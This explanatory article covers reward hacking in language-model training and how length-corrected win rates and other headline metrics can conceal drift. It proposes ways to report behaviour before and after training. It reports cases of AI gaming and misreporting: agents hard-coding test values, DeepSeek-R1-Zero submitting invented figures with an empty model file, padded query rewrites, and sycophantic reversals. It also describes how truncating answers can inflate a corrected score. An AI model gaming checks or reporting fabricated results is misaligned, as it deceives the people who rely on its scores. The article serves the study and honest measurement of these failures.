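# How Corrected Headline Metrics Can Hide Reward Hacking, and What Reports Should Disclose

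## How a good score can conceal a change in behaviour

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward or score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what its designers meant it to measure. For example, a chatbot might pad every answer because its scorer gives long answers higher marks. In language models, the problem arises mainly during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which developers score the model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model may write longer answers, flatter its users, add unnecessary headings and bullet points, or pass software tests without doing the work the tests are meant to check. Meanwhile, the headline metric, the one number that an abstract, launch post or leaderboard puts first, can stay flat or rise. This usually happens without anyone lying, because the headline number depends on several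 ordinary choices about measurement, most of which are easy to defend individually.

### Learning from feedback and from checks

Language models start out as predictors of text, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn them into assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process in three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow questions. Next, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and use those choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting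 point. If raters mostly pick the warmer of two replies to somebody panicking about a presentation, warmer replies score higher and the finished model is warmer.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, in which a program compares the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a set of tests replaces the answer key. Rubrics fall between these checks and a reward model. A developer writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and a model judges which ones an answer meets. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the sum of the positive weights. A medical answer might gain five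 points for naming the warning signs and lose three for inventing a dose.

Each of these rewards is a stand-in. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, writes the shortfall as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where r* is what the developers actually want from answer y to prompt x, and r̃ is the reward they are able to compute. A reward model squeezes many people's varied judgements into one number. An answer key covers the final answer and none of the reasoning that led to it. Early in training this hardly matters, since better answers do tend to earn more. Under heavier pressure, as Lambert describes, the reward goes on climbing while real quality peaks and then falls. Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

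### Judges and win rates

Once training ends, somebody has to decide whether the model improved. A judge is the person or model that decides which answer is better or whether an answer passes; GPT-4 choosing between two replies to the same email is acting as one. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to repair, works this way, so a model that wins on 483 of the instructions has a win rate of about 60%. (Strictly, the benchmark averages the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins.)

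Judges often share the preferences that shaped the reward. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) describes GPT-4 picking a redundant answer to a simple question, apparently because its length alone made it look more informative. When Dubois and colleagues prompted one version of GPT-4 to be concise, its win rate was 22.9%; when they prompted it to give as much detail as possible, the rate was 64.3%, without any retraining. If a developer trains against raters who favour long answers and then measures with a judge that also favours them, the win rate will rise along with the word count.

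### What drifts

Behavioural drift is a change in how a model behaves between the start and end of training, whether or not it is reward hacking. A model whose typical answer grows from 200 words to 400 has drifted. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for it. Let g be any measure of a trait in an answer (say, 1 if the answer runs past 500 words and 0 if it does not), r the reward, and β the strength of the training pressure. Then, for a given prompt,

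average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the starting model's own answers and Z, the average of e^(βr), is always positive. In words: a trait becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the model was already giving, it tends to go with high reward. Under light pressure the right-hand side shrinks to roughly β times the covariance of g with r, so the trait spreads if answers that have it earn more on average than answers that lack it. The shift is small when the starting model shows the trait nearly always or nearly never. The theorem describes an idealised optimum that real training algorithms only approach, but it explains why the same few drifts keep turning up: they are the traits that raters and judges reward.

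Verbosity is the most familiar of them. Wang and colleagues explain that raters find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness, so the model learns in training to pad its text with repetition and empty phrases. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even when it conflicts with fact or sound judgement, such as congratulating a user who proposes that 7 × 8 is 54. It came to wide public attention in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot extremely agreeable. Formatting drift is the growing use of headings, bold type, numbered lists and emojis. Lambert prints one model's answers to the same question before and after preference training. The two contain similar information, but the later one is longer and uses numbered points with bold labels.

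A similar problem arises with agents, which are models that use tools to work through tasks of many steps, such as repairing a piece of software. An agent's reward or score often depends on a test instead of a reader's taste. The United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation records for agents that had exploited such tests. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines the behaviour as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and its implementation, in a way that undermines the measurement. In the standard example, which CAISI gives, the evaluator wants the agent to fix a fault, but the grader only checks that the unit tests pass, and the agent writes the expected values straight into the code. This is an exploited run, meaning that the model got its result through a loophole or a forbidden strategy.

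A good test score does not reveal how an agent achieved it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and kept back a second set that combined the same features in realistic use. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Agents attempt to cheat much more often than they succeed. CAISI found successful cheating to be relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, and Hamin and Edelman give lower bounds of 0.1% to 4.8% of the records, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined for cheating attempted it some of the time, though its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

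### Drift that is not hacking

The covariance formula applies to good traits as well as bad ones. If accurate answers earn more reward, the model drifts towards accuracy. Longer answers may likewise simply be better ones. Lambert points out that ordinary users of Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, often like long and complete answers, and cites the model Starling Beta, whose answers grew longer in training while it climbed ten places in those votes.

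*Explaining Length Bias* gives a rough estimate of how much of raters' preference for detailed answers is due to length itself. Human raters preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to AlpacaEval's standard reference answers 61.6% of the time, and its concise answers only 10.8% of the time. With reference answers adapted to similar lengths, the figures were 56.0% and 29.6%. About half of the gap remained, which suggests that raters also preferred the detailed answers for reasons other than length.

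In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers met more of the rubric items that require something to be present, but they also contained more claims, each with some risk of being wrong, and factual accuracy fell. The paper reports these as correlations and does not establish that length was the cause.

Reporting drift therefore requires less evidence than calling it reward hacking. To report drift, a developer needs only one measurement, taken before and after. To call it reward hacking, someone must also show that the quality the reward is meant to measure got worse, or at least failed to improve as the reward did. People who object that publishing answer lengths penalises helpful models confuse these two claims. Publishing a length figure doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the figure is useful even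 before anyone has determined whether the extra words are worthwhile.

### The hypothetical score and the delivered behaviour

Judges favour longer answers, so evaluators have good reason to correct for length. The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues explicitly describe as what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. This corrected score comes from a statistical model fitted to real comparisons, and no judge compares the equal-length answers it describes.

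Suppose, for example, that the baseline writes 250 words per answer. Before training, the model also writes 250 words and wins 45% of comparisons, so its raw score (before any adjustment) and corrected score are both 45%. After training, it writes 500 words and wins 60%, and the correction lowers this to 46%.

A launch post could truthfully announce a length-controlled win rate of 46%, up a point, since the judge would barely notice a difference between the old and new models at equal length. But users now get 500 words where they used to get 250, and the longer answers take more time to read and, on many services, cost more. The raw win rate of 60% is also accurate, because the judge does prefer what the model now writes. Published alone, though, it would mislead in the opposite direction, because readers would attribute the whole fifteen-point gain to better content.

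So both numbers can be right, and the mistake is publishing only one. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes a practical case for having both, because a model's drop under length control measures how much of its score depended on length. Here that drop is fourteen points, which a reader can't calculate from a single figure. Readers also can't tell from the two percentages that the answers doubled in length, so a report has to give that increase as a separate number.

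A corrected score can also hide exploits in tests of agents. If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks but exploits the test in 20 of those 70, a corrected score of 50 is a fair estimate of how often it does the job properly. The customer still receives an agent that takes a loophole in one task in five. A researcher comparing two training methods may want the corrected score, but a company about to give the agent access to its code needs the exploit rate.

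### Three situations that critics merge

Arguments about corrected scores tend to go wrong because people treat very different conduct as one offence.

Sometimes a developer applies a sound correction and reports it in full. Yin and colleagues do this for Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers with those of an older GPT-4. Their chat-trained model scores 79.4% before style control, an adjustment for length and formatting, and 77.0% after it. A model they trained on maths problems scores 64.2% before and 62.8% after. Readers can see from the four figures that style accounts for little of the gap between the two models. Adjusting the scores in this way is good practice and is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

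Sometimes an equally sound correction is reported without the raw score. The same paper's main results table gives only length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval. Its readers lose little, because Yin and colleagues say that some of their models write longer answers, and they plot the median lengths. A short launch post might omit both the remark and the plot, and its readers would then not learn about the longer answers, even if every statement in the post were true. Such reporting is incomplete, usually because of convention or lack of space.

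Reward hacking can emerge from training without anyone intending it, but gaming is deliberate. A developer arranges the system or the report to get a published figure that they know is unrepresentative. Dubois and colleagues foresaw that one way to do this would be to truncate the answers on which a model does badly, so that the length correction would attribute the losses to brevity and restore the lost points. They adjusted their statistical model to prevent this.

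When a report gives only a corrected score, readers can't tell whether the developer left out the raw score deliberately or out of habit. They have reason to ask for the raw score, but accusing the developer of gaming requires more evidence, such as signs that it had the raw figures, understood them and removed them, or that it tampered with the answers. Defenders are also wrong to assume that proving a correction statistically sound settles whether the raw score should be disclosed.

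### Where drift drops out of sight

Corrections are only one way to lose a change in behaviour. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, describe benchmark scores, reward signals and safety metrics that all improve while the qualities behind them remain uncertain. On the way from a trained model to a published number, drift can disappear at five points:

- Correction: an adjustment for length or style takes out of the score the very trait that training increased.
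- Judge: a judge with the same tastes as the reward model gives the drifted answers high marks, and the drift passes for improvement.
- Average: a composite score, which combines several measurements into one number, lets gains in coding or maths offset a rise in flattery.
- Scoring of exploits: evaluators can count exploited runs as failures, count them as successes or drop them, and the resulting score does not reveal how many there were.
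- Selection of results: a developer who picks which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in training) and which benchmarks to publish can leave out the ones where the drift shows.

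## Recording behaviour before and after training

All five mechanisms act on answers the model has already produced, so a developer who measures the raw answers first will have a record of the change whatever the headline metric shows. To do this, the developer chooses one set of prompts, runs the starting model and several later checkpoints on it under identical settings, keeps every answer, and counts the behaviour of interest. Identical settings means the same system prompt, sampling temperature and maximum answer length, and for agents the same tools and time limit. Changing any of these can lengthen answers or make exploits more likely, even without training.

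### What to count

Length is the easiest thing to measure, in words or in tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate). Reports should give it alongside the truncation rate, which is the share of answers cut off at the maximum length, often mid-sentence.

For formatting, a short program can count headings, bullet points, bold phrases and emojis. It suits this better than a model judge because it gives the same count every time and isn't biased by stylistic preferences. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, used a program to scan 420 agent transcripts from each end of training. The share of runs in which the agent read back a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and malformed tool calls fell from 1.07% of all calls to 0.15%. Both changes are improvements, but the same scan would also have caught worse behaviour. The transcripts come from the training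 run itself, so the tasks at the two ends may differ. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing an agent before and after reinforcement learning on the same 100 held-out software tasks. Training turned 18 failures into passes and one pass into a failure.

Recording agreement with false user claims takes more care, because models also change their answers when the user applies no pressure. In SycEval, one of three tests that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran on open models, the model answers a maths or medical question and the user then pushes back with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The relevant figure is how often the model gives up a correct answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured 741 checkpoints of 30 open model lineages and included a control in which the user only mentions having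 looked at the question again. At the end of the first pretraining stage of one model, OLMo-3 7B, the average probability of a changed answer after that remark was 46%, all of which a test without such a control would have counted as sycophancy.

Training changes which questions a model initially answers correctly, so "correct answers given up" may cover different questions before and after training. Huang and Cai avoid this problem by writing the model's first answer themselves. A developer can also compare checkpoints only on questions that every checkpoint initially answered correctly.

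For agents, the measurement is the exploit rate, the share of all runs that were exploited. A report must state the denominator, since 20 exploited runs are 20% of 100 attempts but 29% of 70 passes. Ulurmak and Kurban say a defensible report should also state the unit it counts, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding that a run was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole.

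### Why a mean is not enough

*EIBench* (2026) tracks a model trained to support distressed users in eight-turn conversations. The paper reports reply length at each turn for five checkpoints on the same 213 scenarios. Before training, replies grew steadily from 78 characters in the first turn to 161 in the last. By step 180, they began at 103, peaked at 122 in the third turn and ended at 109. Because opening replies had grown by about a third and closing replies had shrunk by about a third, the average length over the whole conversation could have barely changed.

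Opposite changes in good and bad answers can also cancel out in an average. In one experiment in *DeReason* (2026), a paper on training for general reasoning, answers at every score level started at about 1,200 tokens. During reinforcement learning, high-scoring answers stayed the same length or grew, while low-scoring ones fell below 500 tokens. A single mean length would combine the two groups, and would also shift whenever the mix of good and bad answers changed.

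A report should give at least the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of answer length, and preferably a plot of the whole distribution. It should also give the truncation rate, because a length limit lowers the mean when answers would otherwise exceed it.

### Why the baseline is the starting model

Developers often compare a new model with a competitor's model or their own last release. Those comparisons help buyers, but they can't show what a stage of training changed. Measuring that change requires using the exact checkpoint from which the stage began as the baseline.

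The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the result. Yang and colleagues ran SycEval on OLMo 3 7B at each stage of its development. The model gave up correct answers at a rate of 78.4% after pretraining, 60.5% after supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers), 63.8% after preference training and 67.9% after final reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer could truthfully report that sycophancy had fallen by 10.5 points since pretraining, even though the reinforcement learning stage raised it by 4.1 points. The same stage also added 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' stated opinions, the largest rise of any stage, although its reward came from automatic checks and not from people who might enjoy agreement.

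A high final level of a behaviour is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused it. Across three model families and three tests, Yang and colleagues found that models were on average about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were at the end of training. Answer length also depends on the starting point. When *DeReason* began from a fine-tuned model that was already verbose, reinforcement learning shortened high-scoring answers from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000.

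Developers should also keep the results for each prompt, because two models with similar averages may fail on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which moral questions a released model would give way on under pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from its own checkpoint at the preceding training stage removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for behaviour without pressure. Predicting from a sibling model, trained differently from the same base, removed 19%.

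Several checkpoints are better than two because they show whether the behaviour and the reward moved together. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a run in which none of the first 400 training answers used a certain format and 391 of the last 400 did. Typical length rose from about 30 tokens to 67. The final evaluator rejected the format, but the training judge gave 270 of those 391 answers a favourable score. The average reward fell over the same period, from −1.10 to −1.41. The judge therefore failed to discourage the format, but there is no sign that the format raised the reward, as it would in a textbook case of reward hacking. Typical length in the other runs on the same task stayed between 21 and 41 tokens, so an average over runs would have understated the increase in this one.

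### How much of the gain is length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF in three settings: web questions with human ratings (WebGPT), technical questions ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with machine-generated preferences (RLCD). After training, the average answer had grown from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

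To find out how much of the rise in reward came with this growth, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the models only within each bucket:

non-length gain = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (average reward after − average reward before, in bucket b)

Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket b, counting both models, and N is the total. If training had only moved answers into longer buckets, the sum would be zero, however much the overall reward had risen. The share of the reward gain that remained within buckets was only 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

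The 2% figure is fragile because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped on WebGPT and Stack, so few buckets held answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which held the average length on WebGPT to 120 tokens. The share of the gain that remained after accounting for length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain in two of the three settings. These results don't prove that the extra words were padding, because the calculation also attributes any benefit of fuller answers to length.

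In their next experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, 1 − |length / target − 1|, and trained again. A panel of simulated annotators then compared each model with the starting model on 500 held-out prompts per setting.

| Setting | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers |
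|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward based only on length reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The last column shows results for the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the model trained on length, but still lost slightly more often than they won. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model ruled out repetition and pushed the model towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

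The models and judges are old, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The lesson that still applies to reporting is that a 58% win rate does not show whether the reward model learned anything about quality that a word count would have missed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, proposed a remedy: plot score against verbosity. They trained Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens at the start, under many different settings, and evaluated three checkpoints from each run: one at step 500, the last one, and the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 compared each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts, and the score was

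50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

so that 50 means no net change. Each checkpoint becomes a point on the plot, and the upper edge of the cloud, called the Pareto front, shows the best score available at each length. One training method beats another if its front is higher at the same length. Unlike a length-controlled win rate, the plot uses only scores that models actually obtained.

The front also has a weakness as a disclosure because it shows only the best points from a large search. A developer releasing a single model should plot that model's path, beginning with the starting model. If the judge's scores rise along the path while answer length stays about the same, the answers are getting better. If scores rise only as answers get longer, the developer needs to explain the gain further.

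### Answers that grew to the limit

Plesner and colleagues provide a good current example of drift that a headline would not show. Their main finding is that inexpensive graders can train a model nearly as well as costly ones, with average score gaps of one to three points from the best grader they tested. An appendix reports answer lengths for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on legal and financial questions. With every grader, the mean rose from about 1,900 tokens (legal) and 2,400 (finance) to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit was cutting off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run.

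They write that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking, and that the figures do not separate useful elaboration from verbosity or exploitation. They are right not to conclude more, because they measured the drift clearly but did not measure whether a 4,900-token answer is better than a 2,400-token one.

Truncation also makes the graders harder to compare. In the finance run with GPT-oss-120B as grader, the truncation rate rose from 9% to 96%, and the model finished with a score of 0.38, compared with 0.45 and 0.46 in the runs graded by two Gemma models. GPT-oss-120B may have been a worse teacher, or the limit may have removed parts of the answers that would have earned points. Plesner and colleagues say that readers should interpret these final scores with the limit in mind. They report the growth in length openly but inconspicuously, in an appendix that the limitations section points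 to. The abstract does not mention it.

Answer length can also drift downward. The average answer from a smaller model trained on medical questions with a weak grader fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49.

### A cap that hid the excess

Besides blurring the results, a length limit can become part of the exploit, as *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes. The paper's model rewrites search queries for a large short-video service. Its reward depends on how the service's own relevance model scores videos against the first 30 tokens of the rewritten query, which are all the service uses.

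During a pilot, rewrites slowly grew longer and the truncation rate climbed sharply while every reward metric kept improving. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to hedge by adding clauses that named several things the user might want. The relevance model scored these rewrites slightly higher because of the extra keywords. The 30-token limit hid any further growth from the reward metrics, because a rewrite cut off at the limit earned the same reward as one that ended there naturally.

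Their fix multiplies the reward by

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^c

where L is the rewrite's length in tokens and c is 1 if the limit cut it off and 0 otherwise. A truncated 30-token rewrite loses about 3% of its reward. To test the penalty, they trained two candidates on the same week of data, one with it and one without, and compared them on the following week. Average length fell from 27.56 tokens to 22.89, and the truncation rate from 82% to 38%. This is about as clear a case against relying on means as one could want: 27.56 looks harmless under a limit of 30, but 82% does not.

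The main reward also rose, from 1.334 to 1.352, but by the paper's definition it includes the penalty, so shorter rewrites would raise it slightly anyway. The average relevance score for videos that users had engaged with is better evidence because it includes no penalty, and it rose from 0.374 to 0.394. The shorter rewrites therefore lost no benefit that the hedging had provided, at least by the service's own measure. This makes the case for reward hacking much stronger here than in the legal and financial runs.

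Wen and colleagues now deploy a new weekly version only if its reward metrics improve and four behavioural metrics, including length and truncation, stay within set bounds. Of 20 candidates over five months, four failed these checks, three of them only on the behavioural metrics. In those three cases, rewards were flat and the problem did not return the next week, so the failures look more like passing drift than exploitation.

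### What a sibling comparison can show

Outsiders rarely have access to the starting model, so they often compare two related released models instead. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares DeepSeek-V3, which Thaman describes as relying mainly on supervised fine-tuning, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Both work as agents on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Fixed rules search each run's log for exploits, while a separate program, outside the agent's reach, recomputes whether the result is correct.

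In one exploited run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the script for checking its submission, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted invented performance figures with an empty file.

Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3's runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% of R1-Zero's (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's exploit rate was higher in all four task families. R1-Zero also succeeded more often (81.2% versus 77.8%), so a table with only success rates would have shown a modest improvement.

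V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, and they faced the same tasks with the same tools, so differences in size or pretraining text can't explain the gap in their exploit rates. But both were trained separately from a base model that Thaman did not test. Reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's exploit rate, V3's fine-tuning may have lowered its own, or both. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational and describes the result as an association.

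Evidence from other companies is consistent with this but doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, and its reasoning model o3 had a rate of 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training includes reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process, both scored 0.0% on the standard tasks. The reward and the rest of the training evidently matter a great deal, whatever reinforcement learning contributes.

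The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. R1-Zero's rate is about 23 times V3's on the standard versions, but less than six times V3's on harder versions (22.3% against 3.9%). Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask anyone who quotes a multiplier to give the absolute rates too. Counts would also help, because V3's family rates of 0.4% to 0.8% don't match the reported sample size. Thaman reports ten instances per family with six steps each, so one exploit among those 60 scored steps would be 1.7%. V3's rates must use another denominator or some weighting.

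To show that a training ingredient caused a change in behaviour, a developer would train twice from the same checkpoint, changing only that ingredient, and repeat the pair with several random seeds. The two CoRe candidates come close to this design, but each was trained only once. Outsiders usually can't run this experiment, which is a strong reason for developers to publish measurements of their own starting models.

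### A model drift table

The table below shows a compact way to report these measurements. The numbers are invented and continue the earlier examples of a chatbot whose answers double from 250 to 500 words and an agent that exploits one task in five. The maximum answer length is about 750 words, and every column uses the same prompts and settings.

If a developer runs each task several times, it should calculate the margin of error by resampling tasks rather than individual runs, because repeated runs of one task tend to involve the same loophole. The table should include the raw win rate so that readers can compare it with response length at each checkpoint, as in the ODIN plot.

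| Measurement | Starting model | One third of training | Two thirds | Final model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (words) | 250 | 330 | 430 | 500 | 2,000 answers to 500 prompts |
| Median length (words) | 240 | 310 | 415 | 490 | same answers |
| 10th to 90th percentile (words) | 110–400 | 150–560 | 200–735 | 240–750 | same answers |
| Truncated answers | 1% | 3% | 8% | 14% | same answers |
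| Answers with headings or bullet points | 22% | 35% | 58% | 71% | same answers, counted by program |
| Correct answers given up after a false claim | 18% | 21% | 27% | 31% | 400 questions that all four checkpoints answered correctly |
| Correct answers given up after a neutral remark | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% | same questions |
| Exploited runs | 6 of 300 (2%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 36 of 300 (12%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 100 tasks, three runs each |
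| Raw win rate | 45% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 500 prompts, same judge and baseline |

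## Length corrections

In the drift table, the chatbot's raw win rate rises from 45% to 60% while its answers double in length. The length-controlled win rate uses existing comparisons to estimate how many of those fifteen points the model would have kept at its old length. Some researchers still report it as their headline metric in late 2026.

### How the AlpacaEval correction works

For each of its 805 instructions, AlpacaEval records the lengths of the two answers and the judge's probability of preferring the model's answer to the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting probabilities, to these records:

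P(judge prefers the model on instruction x) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ_x)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. Inside it are three terms:

- Model: θ is the judge's general leaning towards this model over the baseline.
- Length: d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d across the instructions, and φ is how strongly the judge's preference moves with length. The tanh function keeps d / s between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less.
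- Instruction: γ_x is how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this model's chances.

The difficulties come from a single fit to all the models on the leaderboard, and θ, φ and ψ are then fitted for one model at a time. Adding a new model therefore leaves the older scores unchanged.

The correction itself is the second step. They set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction, and take the average:

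corrected score = 100 × average over x of logistic(θ + ψ · γ_x)

The length-corrected result behaves like an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and a score of 60% becomes 40% if the model and the baseline are swapped.

Suppose that θ is 0.1, φ is 1, and on a typical instruction the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76. If we ignore the instruction term, the raw win rate is logistic(0.1 + 0.76), or about 70%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to logistic(0.1), or 52.5%.

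Suppose a second model also has a θ of 0.1 but writes answers as long as the baseline's. Its raw and corrected win rates are both 52.5%. The correction has worked as intended, because it gives the same score to two models that are equally good apart from length. But a reader who sees only "52.5%" can't tell which model a customer would get.

Even the drop from 70% to 52.5% is a poor measure of how much longer the answers are. The standard deviation s comes from the model's own answers, so if every difference in length doubled, d / s would not change. The drop depends on how the judge responds to the extra length, so a judge that ignored length would produce no drop, however long the answers became.

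### The case for correcting

Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-corrected win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested, the correction reduced the normalised standard deviation between prompts from about 25% to 10%.

After correction, asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its score by 5 points, from 25.3% to 30.3%, compared with 8.7 points before correction. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a detailed answer may be better in content as well as longer.

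The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to the one on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, with moderate evidence that the difference was real (a bootstrap p-value of 0.07). *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison and found a similar rise, from 0.927 to 0.975, on the Arena ranking from February 2024. On an August ranking with more models, the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953, but on a version of that ranking that was itself adjusted for length, it rose from 0.917 to 0.969.

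That pattern fits Lambert's observation that Arena's voters often like long answers. The corrected score agrees best with people's votes when those votes are also corrected for length. It is a good estimate of quality at equal length, but a less certain guide to which model people will prefer in practice.

### Reading the three numbers together

The leaderboard table in Dubois and colleagues shows what a full report looks like. These rows come from March 2024:

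| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |

In an example with real models, GPT-4 and the Snorkel system have corrected scores only 0.2 points apart, but the Snorkel system's answers are more than twice as long as GPT-4's and its raw win rate is more than twice as high. Anyone choosing between them for a help desk would want to know about these differences, which the corrected column alone doesn't show. The raw column alone would be worse, because it puts the Snorkel system well ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

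The correction raises some scores and lowers others. Claude 3 Opus gains 11.4 points because its answers are shorter than the baseline's. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. The table can't prove this because it doesn't include the same models before RLHF.

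### Where the estimate breaks down

Dubois and colleagues tested the truncation trick mentioned earlier by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but correcting for length with a plain regression raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to brevity.

Their remedy is a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length. It reduced the corrected score to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on honest entries. That is still more than three times the raw score, so the penalty limits the trick without preventing it. Publishing the raw score and the average length would expose the trick immediately.

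Very long answers can also distort the regression, even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained two small models over three rounds. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, GPT-4o rated them alongside an answer of its own, and training pushed the model towards the higher-rated answers. The abstract reports that length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. It omits that the average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral.

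The body of the paper gives all of these lengths, along with the raw scores. Tsai and colleagues write that growth in length does not demonstrate reward hacking by itself, but that reward hacking would produce it. They suggest comparing answers of matched length to find out whether reward hacking occurred. The abstract is incomplete, but the paper as a whole reports the results well, and nothing suggests deceit.

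Surprisingly, Mistral's raw score rose from 5.5% to 18.5%, ending only 0.1 points from its corrected score. A reader who judged the effect of length by that gap would conclude that length had none. GPT-4o may have given no credit for the thousands of extra characters, or the regression may have failed to separate length from quality. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, very few comparisons are between answers of equal length, and the corrected score becomes an extrapolation. Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated the correction for answers this long.

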